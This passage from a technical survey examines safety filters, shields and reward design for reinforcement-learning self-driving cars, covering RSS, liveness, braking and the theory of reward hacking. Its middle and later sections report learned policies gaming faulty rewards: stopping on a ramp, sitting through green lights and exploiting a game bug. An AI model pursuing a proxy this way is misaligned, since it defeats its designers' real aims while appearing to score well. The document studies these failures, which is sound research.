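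Intel's undated brochure *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)* claims that the model lets a car drive right up to a precise limit of "safe but assertive" manoeuvres, unlike automated cars so cautious that they frustrate everyone around them. It cites Intel's test fleet in Jerusalem but gives no measurements. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) discusses the trade-off more openly, saying that over-cautious driving would worsen traffic flow and annoy other drivers, and it leaves the balance to the choice of parameters.

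The study of Shanghai motorway data also found standard RSS too conservative. With the 34-metre gap for a car that holds its speed during its response time, the flow would rise by a fifth, to about 2,800, but using that gap means weakening an assumption in the safety proof.

### The car that never merges

A parked car breaks no rule against hitting things, so standing still satisfies most safety specifications. These specifications omit liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens, such as the car merging or taking its exit. A shield computed only from a ban on collisions therefore lets the car wait forever at the end of the slip road.

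Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, built shields that account for liveness. Their specifications have the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees", and a guarantee may be G F p, meaning that p happens again and again. The winning region contains only states from which the system can keep reaching its goals. The shield blocks any action that would make a goal unreachable, such as entering a dead end. It does not force the agent to pursue the goal, so an overly cautious policy could still leave the car waiting at the end of the slip road when the shield permits it to merge.

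Their main example, a pump in a mine, also shows the kind of assumption such a guarantee needs. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. Because the methane might never leave, engineers can guarantee that high water always clears eventually only if they assume that methane repeatedly stays away for two steps in a row. A guarantee of merging would need a similar assumption, that other drivers keep leaving large enough gaps, which they may not do on a crowded motorway.

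"Eventually" also sets no deadline, and the exit in the motorway example is 400 metres away. "Take the exit within 400 metres" is a safety specification, because once the car drives past the exit, it has irreversibly violated the specification. A shield could enforce this in principle, but if neighbouring drivers can close every gap, no action guarantees that the car reaches the exit, so it starts outside the winning region.

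Georgescu and colleagues also let the software repair a specification that turns out to be wrong. When the environment breaks an assumption, the software weakens the assumption, weakens a guarantee too if it has to, and computes a new shield. They tested this by training agents in a mine where methane and high water never occurred together, then running them in one where they did:

| System | Met the repaired specification | Average reward |
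|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no shield | Never | −672 |
| Learned policy, fixed shield | Never | −747 |
| Learned policy, adaptive shield | Always | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired specification | Always | −1,018 |

Compliance reduced the learned policy's reward, but by far less than replacing the policy with a fixed controller did. The fixed shield in the table failed because it let actions through whenever its rules permitted none.

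In a test on the submarine game Seaquest, oxygen ran out faster than the designers had assumed. The agent with the adaptive shield stayed safe and scored 59 on average. Two agents trained with constraints to be careful were just as safe but scored only 20 and 22. So a filter can reduce progress less than training the policy to be cautious does.

Neither test involved driving, and the repair method would be hard to use in a car. The software pauses the agent while it works out the new shield, which isn't possible for a car at motorway speed. A carmaker would also have to decide in advance which guarantees the software may never weaken. In Seaquest, the software dropped only goals about reaching divers and kept the rule about oxygen.

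The best recent figures on cars that fail to merge come from a simulated slip road. Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, trained groups of automated cars to merge among simulated human drivers and published the results in November. In the densest setting, four or five automated cars shared the road with as many human-driven ones, and the merging section was 100 metres long. An episode counted as a success only if nobody crashed and every car that started on the slip road merged:

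| Method, dense traffic | Success | Crash | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARGO | 31.0% | 4.7% | 64.3% |
| Safe-MAA2C, a learned method for merging | 18.0% | 10.7% | 71.3% |
| MAPPO, the general learning method CARGO builds on | 12.3% | 11.0% | 76.7% |
| Model predictive control, which plans by optimisation | 18.7% | 45.0% | 36.3% |

CARGO had the highest success rate and the lowest crash rate of the eight methods compared. It avoided collisions in 95% of episodes, but in almost two thirds of episodes at least one car on the slip road had not merged by the end. In light traffic, it succeeded in 88% of episodes and crashed in 2%. CARGO applies its safety constraints during training and has no run-time filter, so a filter did not cause these failures, but they show that a method with a low crash rate can still make poor progress.

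### Hard braking and the driver behind

A filter meant to prevent rear-end crashes can cause one by braking so suddenly that the car behind hits the self-driving car. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart, when the filter brakes at 8 m/s². If the human driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide with a speed difference of 43 km/h. If the filter brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the same driver closes the gap by only about 5 metres before matching speeds. RSS would hold the driver behind responsible for the crash, but the self-driving car's passengers could still be hurt.

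Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves argued in 2018 that a car braking at 1.5g, as some automatic emergency braking systems do, might get hit from behind. They offer no crash data on how often this happens, but they quote an insurance-industry study in which cars with collision warnings and emergency braking had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. That is good evidence that sudden braking does more good than harm in the systems already on sale. But those systems brake only when a collision is a second or two away, and a filter that enforces a safe distance would intervene far more often.

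Their remedy, the gentle early braking that Mobileye has proposed for human drivers, limits jerk, the rate at which braking builds up. The safe distance then has to allow for the slower build-up. If braking grows at j metres per second cubed until it reaches b, that takes T = b/j seconds, and the required gap is

d = vT − jT³/6 + (v − jT²/2)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v and u are again the speeds of the rear and front cars, and B is the front car's hardest braking. With both cars at 30 m/s, b at 6 and B at 8, and no separate response time:

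| Build-up of braking | Gap | Flow per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 19 m | 4,500 |
| 5 m/s³ | 36 m | 2,600 |
| 2 m/s³ | 62 m | 1,600 |

So the gentler braking that protects the driver behind requires a longer gap in front. In this example, going from the second row to the third reduces the lane's capacity by more than a third.

Gentle braking also makes false alarms less harmful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that manufacturers tune emergency systems to make false alarms extremely rare, which causes the systems to miss more real dangers. A system that only brakes mildly can react to weaker evidence. They estimate that such a system would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, but this figure assumes one failure in every hundred dangerous situations and does not come from a trial.

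### Adding a filter after training

A developer can train the policy with the filter running or add the filter to a policy that is already trained. In the Snake tests, the choice made little difference as long as the shield was on. The agent trained without the shield had already learned to avoid most collisions, so the shield seldom overrode its actions.

A policy that has finished training does much worse when the filter blocks the only route it knows. Jin and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid, then placed obstacles across its usual path and added a filter that replaced every unsafe move with a stop. The agent avoided every collision but never reached its goal. On a second map, where a gate stayed shut until the third step, the same filter made the agent wait and then take the shortest route. Stopping works well when the obstacle will soon go away, but very badly when it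 stays in place, as a broken-down lorry would.

Their own filter, which simulates the consequences of its interventions, got the agent to the goal on both maps. When it looked one step ahead, routes were about 6% longer than the shortest. Each decision on the gate map took about a quarter longer than with the stopping filter. Retraining the agent on the changed map gave a perfect route on the first grid, but one 35% too long on the second. Traffic is closer to a map with roaming obstacles, which these tests did not include. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle able to move one cell at a time could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of their grid.

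Training with the filter on can speed up learning considerably. In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) trained a simulated car to stay in its lane. Once the car was more than halfway from the centre of the road to the edge, their filter reversed any command to steer towards that edge. The policy converged in 40 episodes with the filter, while the same learning algorithm needed many more without it. Some of that gain comes from the rule itself, which already contains much of the solution to a lane-keeping task.

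Politowicz and colleagues also tried a shield computed in advance by the method of Alshiekh and colleagues. This car learned to stay on the road too, but its momentum often carried it very close to the right-hand edge. They suspect that it used the shield as a "crutch", which they attribute to training that credited the policy's original choice with the result of the action the shield substituted.

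### When filtering costs nothing in the long run

Crediting the original choice can nevertheless lead to the best possible safe driving. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved this for an ideal filter. Let Ω be the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe for ever, the counterpart of the water tank's winning region. A perfect filter φ turns a proposed action a into φ(s, a), and has two properties:

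- φ(s, a) always keeps the agent in Ω.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a already keeps the agent in Ω.

During training, the filter is part of the agent's environment. If the agent chooses action a in state s, it gets the reward and next state that φ(s, a) produces. Any policy run through the filter is safe, so its return cannot exceed that of the best safe policy. The filter never alters a safe action, so the best safe policy gets the same return with the filter as without it. The highest possible return with the filter on is therefore the best safe policy's return. If training with the filter on gets within ε of that return, the filtered policy is within ε of the best safe policy.

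Few of the theorem's conditions hold on a road:

| Condition | On the road |
|---|---|
| The filter permits every action that keeps the agent in Ω | RSS can reject a safe action because it ignores swerving |
| Ω is not empty | If any neighbour may swerve at any moment, a moving car may have no state that is safe for certain |
| The probabilities of what happens next never change | Rain changes the grip, and other drivers adapt to the car |
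| Every training run starts in Ω | Easy to arrange in a simulator, but a cut-in can push a real car out of Ω |
| Rewards are bounded | Holds |
| The learning algorithm converges | The theorem takes this as given |

Computing Ω exactly is a further obstacle. Oh and colleagues put the limit at six continuous state variables, fewer than two cars need.

The comparison is also only with the best *safe* policy. If the specification forbids crossing a solid line, the best safe policy waits behind the broken-down lorry for ever, and a filtered car that does the same counts as optimal. The theorem still shows that filtering need not spoil learning. Long-run losses in performance come from filters that block safe actions and from specifications that forbid sensible ones.

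Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot car in two tasks: reaching a goal among four fixed pillars, and driving fast round a circle inside a square wall. One of their filters simulated the fallback manoeuvre after each proposed action and let the action through only if the car could still come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs of each task. A second filter, which used a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method.

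Both filters matched or beat the unfiltered methods in final performance. On the circle task, the simulating filter also sped up learning and led to a clearly higher return. The reward in that task encourages speed close to a wall, so an unfiltered learner wastes many attempts on crashes. The filter helped less in the pillar task, where the direct route was often clear. Nothing else moved in either task, and stopping was always safe.

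The theorem and the lane-keeping result are compatible. The theorem describes the outcome of training if it converges and the filter stays on permanently. The car that drifted to the edge trained for a limited number of episodes and could choose from only five steering actions. Its reward was also the same everywhere on the road, which gave it no incentive to stay away from the edge. Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the same filter, and did not test adding one after training.

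### Looking further ahead and assigning caution

A filter that checks only the next step can permit an action that leads to trouble a few steps later. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, published a remedy in November. Their policy chooses between options, which are whole stretches of driving such as "go to the next junction to the north". The software learns to estimate the probability that an entire option will be safe. If an option takes 20 steps and each is 99% safe, the whole is only 82% safe. The shield then adjusts the policy's preferences:

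new probability of an option = old probability × its safety ÷ the total of these products over all options

Suppose the policy chooses north 80% of the time and west 20%, but north is only 10% safe and west is completely safe. Multiplying each choice's probability by its safety gives 0.08 for north and 0.20 for west. Rescaled to add up to 1, these mean the car now goes north 29% of the time. This shield makes dangerous choices less likely without forbidding them, and it offers no guarantee like the water tank's.

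They tested it in LogiCity, a simulated town on a grid, where pedestrians occupy the shortest route during school hours. On one map the car had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, whatever it wanted to do. A one-step shield lets such a car drive right up to a pedestrian, and by then it may fail to stop. Averaged over ten training runs, option shielding reduced violations on this map by these amounts:

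| Compared with | Safety estimates learned beforehand | Learned during training |
|---|---|---|
| One-step shield | 98% | 75% |
| Options with a penalty for violations | 99% | 79% |
| Options with a safety constraint in training | 99% | 80% |

All the methods learned nearly the best route there, so the extra safety did not reduce performance. On a larger map that required a long detour, the car with the one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal. The unshielded car that chose single steps also failed, so the long route was probably the obstacle. The option-shielded car solved the task. Ascari and colleagues assume correct rules and perfect sensors, and they define stopping as safe in their town. They name tests in CARLA as a next step.

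The merging experiments add a different lesson, about who has to be careful. Teng and colleagues predict how other drivers would respond to each action a car could take, and compare the risk of what it did with that of a safer alternative. The cars that caused the most avoidable risk have to reduce it the most in the next round of training. Teng and colleagues also trained versions in which every car had to reduce risk equally, or in which neither form of correction applied:

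| Safety correction in training | Crashes, light traffic | Average speed | Crashes, dense traffic | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 23.0 m/s | 14.3% | 17.4 m/s |
| Equal for every car | 7.0% | 16.2 m/s | 6.7% | 13.9 m/s |
| By share of avoidable risk | 2.0% | 24.9 m/s | 4.7% | 22.0 m/s |

In light traffic, equal caution slowed everyone by 30% and hardly reduced crashes. Targeted caution gave fewer crashes and higher speeds at both densities. The smaller differences in crash rates could be due to chance, since each figure comes from three sets of 100 test episodes, but the differences in speed are far too large to be. Like targeted caution, RSS places most duties on particular cars, such as the one behind, so it might avoid some of the slowdown that equal caution causes. Testing this would require running the same merge with an RSS filter.

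## Which errors in a driving objective a filter stops

A filter checks a policy's actions, not its objective, so it can stop only those errors in the objective that lead to actions its rules forbid. Its value therefore depends on which errors designers make.

### Four kinds of error

A proxy objective, the measurable stand-in for what designers want, can go wrong in at least four ways. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, name three: wrong weights, wrong measure and too narrow a scope. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe the fourth, a missing consideration.

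| Error | What goes wrong | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The proxy counts the right things but misjudges their relative importance | A crash costs fewer points than a slow journey |
| Wrong measure | The proxy represents the right idea by a quantity that can diverge from it | Average speed stands in for short journeys |
| Missing consideration | The proxy leaves out something that matters | Progress earns points, but violent braking costs nothing |
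| Too narrow a scope | The proxy covers only some places, times or people | A city measures speeds only on motorways, and congestion moves to local streets |

The kinds overlap. Pan and colleagues, for instance, class a cost that the proxy ignores as a wrong measure.

A wrong measure can look sensible. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the share of its route that it completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi.

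Besides the faulty red line, the Tartu policy had no penalty for crossing stop or give-way lines, because the city's map does not distinguish stop signs from the far more common give-way signs. Sisask and colleagues later watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, the junction had no other vehicle, or none that the car had to interact with. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. A filter against collisions could intervene only in that last group.

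### Published rewards that score a crash above staying parked

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. They studied ten of them in depth, writing to the researchers for details the papers had left out, and proposed eight checks:

| Check | What they found, or their example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward prescribe how to drive instead of measuring results? | 13 of the 19 papers clearly do this |
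| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | The other 2 accept a crash every 1.02 km and every 0.11 km |
| Has a policy learned to exploit a loophole? | A racing car hugs the centre of the track, which is not the fastest line |
| Is something missing? | Passenger comfort, for example |
| Does it count something twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both include damage to the car |
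| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Is the published description complete? | Only 1 of the 10 papers was thorough |

Failing one of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward, whereas the last four give only a warning.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. In the reward published with the CARLA simulator, each metre of progress adds 1 point, and the maximum damage from a collision subtracts 0.00002 points. On a one-kilometre route, they estimate 501 points for the car that crashes and 0 for the car that stays parked.

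The third check takes a little more arithmetic. One of the rewards, for crossing a junction, gives 1 point for reaching the far side, deducts 10 for a crash and deducts 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful four-second crossing therefore scores 0.8, waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1, and crashing halfway scores −10.1. If p is the chance of a successful crossing, attempting it scores better than waiting when

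0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) > −1

which means p > 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving over waiting even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so this works out at one crash every 110 metres. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would approve a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

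These figures rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, but the gap is far too large for different assumptions to close. Low penalties also have a practical purpose. Early in training, when a policy crashes constantly, a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. To find the true value, they propose expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020.

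### What newer reward designs changed

Three years later, many of the faults remained. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the papers they reviewed added the reward terms together, that nine ignored comfort, and that none adapted the reward to the driving context. They repeat a warning from Knox and colleagues that if a car loses points for waiting at a blocked road, it may eventually score higher by driving into the obstacle. Under the junction reward above, without its time limit, 200 seconds of waiting would lose as many points as a crash.

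Designers have since tried both simpler and more elaborate rewards. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, reduced the reward at each step to

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

where RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a rule such as the speed limit, and lower while it breaks it. A collision ends the drive and deducts T, which is 1.

An earlier policy called Roach used a reward that gave the car points for matching a target speed. At a red light the target was zero, so the car earned points by standing still. Lights in CARLA stay red for long periods and turn green only briefly, and the policy sometimes learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In most training runs it eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still approached green lights unusually slowly. The reward that replaced it removes the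 incentive to wait because a route offers only 100 points in total, however long the car takes.

On a benchmark that combines route completion with penalties for infractions, the new policy scored 64 and Roach 22. Much of that difference comes from training on 30 times as much data, which the simpler reward made possible. With the same amount of data, and each reward at the better of two training settings, the scores were 38 and 34. The new reward still fails the parked-car check, because a car that crashes halfway gets about 49 points and one that never sets off gets none. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that the policy would not learn to avoid driving.

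Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, went the other way. They organised the terms by priority and built the RSS distances into the reward as a penalty for risk. A policy trained with this penalty crossed simulated junctions without traffic lights:

| | Collisions, lighter traffic | Left the road | Collisions, densest traffic | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
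| Without the risk penalty | 35.5% | 0.2% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| With the risk penalty | 19.6% | 7.3% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

The penalty prevented many collisions, though the car left the road more often. Even with the penalty, a policy can still take a dangerous action and lose points, whereas a filter would remove that action.

In self-play, designers now often train one policy under many sets of weights, as in Tartu, and choose a set afterwards. Rowe and colleagues give the policy the weights as an input and fix them at a "careful-driver" setting when the policy is used. This makes wrong weights much easier to correct, because the network doesn't have to be retrained. But changing the weights can't add a consideration that the objective leaves out. The Tartu policy's objective, for example, had no term for stop signs.

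*SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for driving as people do, because a policy that only maximises its score can behave unpredictably around human drivers. The added reward could teach the policy habits that nobody wrote down, such as leaving a comfortable gap, but it could also teach it people's bad habits.

Other researchers have language models write the reward. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, started from written instructions, used a vision-language model and human feedback to compare the resulting drivers, and produced racing agents competitive with a champion-level one. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) describes a system that writes reward code, aiming for a high task success rate. Both methods automate the trial and error that Knox and colleagues warned about, but they still need a good way to judge the results. If "success" means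 only reaching the destination, an intimidating drive counts.

### The policy that stopped on the ramp

Pan and colleagues studied how the effects of a wrong objective change as the learner becomes more capable. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulations: motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy and scored the policies on a true reward, which they had also written.

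In the traffic simulation, most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. The learned policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars. It receives the position and speed of each of those cars and of the vehicles directly in front of and behind it. The true reward favours short journeys and gentle acceleration, and the four proxies each distort it differently:

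| Proxy | Error | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | Wrong weights | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Wrong weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Replaces journey time with average speed | Wrong measure | Yes, abruptly |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Too narrow a scope | Yes, abruptly |

With average speed as the proxy, small networks learned to merge from the ramp, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp and never merge. The motorway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. The average journey time rose as well, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

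This change happened suddenly at a certain network size, so it was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. Across all four simulations, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly. In the COVID simulation, a larger network imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection, which kept both illness and restrictions low but ignored the political consequences. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced medical risk but raised the total cost to the patient. In Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks usually did better on the true score too. However, some agents found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without firing.

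A proxy can fail in this way even when it usually agrees with the true reward. In the simulations, the two were clearly positively correlated across the trained policy's own runs, except for average speed at the merge.

Pan and colleagues also varied how finely the policy could control acceleration, keeping the network the same size. They rounded each command to the nearest multiple of a step ε. With a step of 1 m/s², for example, a command of 1.3 becomes 1, and with a step of 0.1 it stays at 1.3. Finer steps left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward. In this one simulation, a smaller action set made a wrong objective less harmful.

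This is only weak support for filters, because rounding and filtering remove different commands. Rounding removes accelerations across the whole range, whether or not they are dangerous. Zero is a multiple of every step size, so a stopped car could stay stopped at any resolution. A filter removes only the commands it classifies as dangerous and leaves fine control over the others.

Later driving research offers mixed evidence on whether stronger training makes the results of a wrong objective worse. When Jaeger and colleagues used four times as much data per training update with the Roach reward, the car's score fell from 34 to 2, and on many routes it did not drive at all. But they think training had got stuck on a poor strategy. In the ramp example, the larger networks had instead found a strategy that scored better on the proxy. Sisask and colleagues tried larger networks in preliminary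 experiments and saw little difference in capability.

Pan and colleagues tested detectors rather than action filters. The detectors compare a policy's actions with those of a small, trusted policy and flag large differences, so in principle they could flag a car that refuses to merge, even though it breaks no rule. On the average-speed proxy, two of the three detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 53% and 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The third did so 71% of the time. On a different traffic network, where the objective had the wrong weights, the best detectors reached 89%.

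### Nine cars on the motorway and one on the ramp

An invented example shows why waiting scores well. Nine cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, it travels at 25 m/s and the others slow from 30 to 27 m/s.

| Ramp car | Nine motorway cars | Ramp car's speed | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 27 m/s | 25 m/s | 26.8 m/s |
| Waits | 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 27.0 m/s |

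A policy rewarded for average speed will wait. Merging adds 25 m/s to the total speed but slows each motorway car by 3 m/s, so waiting scores higher whenever the motorway has at least nine cars. With eight cars, merging would give a slightly higher average, 26.8 m/s compared with 26.7 m/s.

Comparing journey times leads to a different answer. A merge delays each of the nine drivers by about 11 seconds over the next three kilometres, or about 100 seconds in total. Once the ramp car has waited longer than that, it has lost more time than it saved the other drivers. Average speed doesn't reflect this loss because a stopped car's speed counts as zero however long it waits.

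The waiting car breaks no collision rule, and a filter might reinforce the error. With the parameters from the motorway example, merging at 25 m/s between cars travelling at 27 m/s requires a gap of about 73 metres: 26 in front, 42 behind and 5 for the car itself. The filter would block a merge into any shorter gap, but it would prevent the wait only if its specification set a deadline for merging.

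### What passes the filter

Filters work best against objectives that penalize collisions too little, because they remove the option of crashing regardless of the penalty. In Heck and colleagues' grid tests, the classical shield prevented every crash by a drone that ignored safety. For RSS, this conclusion rests on its proofs and their assumptions.

RSS can permit intimidating gaps, such as the 16-centimetre sideways gap and the 1.4-second following distance from the earlier examples. A policy trained for speed, with no term for how other people feel, could drive at these limits continuously.

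A policy can also shift risk onto people the objective leaves out. If the objective penalises only the car's own collisions, a policy that brakes late and hard to save time receives no penalty when two drivers behind it collide. RSS does not rule this out either, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas complained.

A more detailed specification would stop many of these behaviours, but only if somebody thought to write the rule. The verdicts below are for RSS and for a shield whose only rule is to avoid collisions:

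| Behaviour | Error | Verdict | What else would stop it | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing because the penalty is too small | Wrong weights | Blocked, if the filter's assumptions hold | A realistic penalty might | Experiment for shields, on a small grid; inferred from the proofs for RSS |
| Waiting on the ramp for ever | Wrong measure | Allowed | A deadline for merging, if traffic leaves a gap | Inferred; Pan and colleagues observed the behaviour without a filter |
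| Waiting at a green light | Wrong measure | Allowed | A deadline for setting off | Inferred; Jaeger and colleagues observed the behaviour without a filter |
| Passing a red light by way of an empty oncoming lane | Wrong measure | Allowed | A ban on using that lane at junctions | Inferred; Sisask and colleagues observed the behaviour without a filter |
| Ignoring a stop sign at an empty junction | Missing consideration | Allowed | A stop-sign rule and a map that marks the signs | Inferred; Sisask and colleagues observed the behaviour without a filter |
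| Driving 16 centimetres from another car | Missing consideration | Allowed by RSS; for a shield, it depends on the model | A wider sideways margin | Inferred from the RSS formula |
| Braking so that two other drivers collide | Too narrow a scope | Allowed, within the braking limit | A rule about crashes between others | Inferred from the rules |

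## The argument that fewer options make a wrong objective safe

Designers who cannot write down everything they want from a car may still manage to write down what it must never do. A filter can then remove every action that leads to one of those outcomes, and the policy can pursue a faulty objective without hurting anyone. The argument needs five premises:

1. The safety specification covers every serious harm.
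2. The filter's model fits the road, including what other drivers do.
3. The car always has at least one permitted action that does no serious harm.
4. Training does not steer the policy towards situations in which the filter makes mistakes.
5. Whatever the policy can still do wrong costs only comfort or time.

The first and last premises differ, though they sound alike, because a list of forbidden outcomes covers single events, while delay and discomfort can build up until they become serious.

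### A guarantee that holds for any reward

The safety proofs for filters do not depend on the objective. The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers every policy that any learning algorithm produces, including partly trained ones. It would still hold if a designer reversed the sign of the collision penalty and so rewarded the car for collisions. A better reward can't provide this guarantee, because it only discourages collisions.

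*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to environments whose probabilities are unknown at the start. The method trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy only to avoid violations. At each step t, the task policy's action goes ahead if the risk of taking it and then handing over to the backup policy is below an allowance εₜ. If the allowances for a whole run add up to no more than ε, the probability of a violation is at most ε. For a drive of 1,000 steps with a total risk of 1%, an equal split allows 0.001% per step.

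The proof holds for any task policy because it relies only on the backup policy and a correct risk check. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves a similar bound for continuous motion. Its backup is a linear controller, which engineers can verify far more easily than a neural network.

A filter can also be reused when the objective changes. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter works for any number of policies as long as the environment and the set of failures stay the same. A developer can therefore correct the reward and retrain without repeating the safety proof.

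A good score does not prove that an agent is safe. When Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to avoid slipping into lava, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

But the theorem of Oh and colleagues also implies that if the reward is wrong, training behind a perfect filter leads to a policy that maximizes that wrong reward as far as the safety constraints allow.

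Two of the premises can fail whatever the objective is. The filter's model doesn't fit a road with undetected black ice, and the car has no harmless action left when another driver cuts in 4 metres ahead at much lower speed. These cases limit where the argument applies. But a car with a flawless objective would crash in them too, so they don't settle whether a filter can make up for a bad objective in other situations.

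Learning the filter's model from data does not easily remove the first of these limits. When RECREG learns its model, its guarantee requires trying every action in every state many times. The number of trials grows with (H/ε)² times the number of states, where H is how many steps ahead the filter must look and ε is the tolerated error. With 50 steps and a tolerated error of one in a million, (H/ε)² alone is 2.5 quadrillion.

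### When two objectives can conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define exactly when training on one objective could damage another. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

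Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true objective gives one point per room, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 true point and 1 proxy point, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 2 true points and no proxy points. The proxy therefore favours the worse plan. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable in this example.

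A single ban could also fix the faulty proxy. If a rule forbids the robot to clean the attic alone, every remaining plan that includes the attic covers at least two rooms, and no plan without the attic covers more than two. The objectives then no longer conflict over any pair of plans. Supporters of filters hope for this effect.

The argument fails if the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans the whole house on half the days and does nothing on the others averages 1.5 true points and 0.5 proxy points. It scores higher than the bedroom-and-kitchen plan on the proxy but lower on the true objective.

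Random choice is also what makes the general result so strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that on the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. The proof is short if a policy may toss a coin at the start and then stick to the outcome:

1. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
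2. Mix these two by following the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Both returns rise steadily as λ goes from 0 to 1.
3. Any other policy π has the same first return as the mixture with λ = α, and the same second return as the mixture with λ = β.
4. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat π on one reward and lose to it on the other. The rewards would then be hackable after all.
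5. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for policies that choose each action from the current state alone. Their proof is longer and uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. The conclusion still holds if we consider only policies with nearly the best possible return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

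A suitably restricted set of policies can avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, every reward has a non-trivial second reward that is unhackable with it but ranks the policies differently. In a world with finitely many states and actions, this covers the policies that never act at random. But the theorem proves only that such a second reward exists, so it gives a designer no reason to think that average speed, or any other proxy already in use, is one.

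### The same theorem behind a shield

A shield restricts what a policy can do, but not in the way that Skalse and colleagues call for. It removes some actions and leaves the policy free to mix the remaining ones in any proportion. If a car may brake at 4 or 6 m/s², its policy can choose the harder braking 10% of the time, or 11%, or any percentage in between.

Alshiekh and colleagues note that a preemptive shield creates a new Markov decision process with fewer actions and with states that also record the shield's memory. The filter of Oh and colleagues also creates a new Markov decision process, but it keeps all the actions and changes what the unsafe ones do. The theorem about hackable rewards applies to Markov decision processes in general, so it should apply to both of these. If it does, two non-trivial objectives can avoid all conflict over the shielded policies only if they rank all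 of those policies identically.

This last step is an inference and not a result from any of the three papers. It holds under these conditions:

- The shielded problem has finitely many states and actions, and the analysis leaves out any state the car can no longer reach. Real speeds and positions are continuous, so for a road the theorem covers only a finite model of it.
- Each reward depends only on the current state and action. A penalty for a third late merge in a row would require the state to include a count of late merges.
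- The policy may act at random. One that always takes its top-ranked action belongs to a finite set, where the objectives may or may not conflict.
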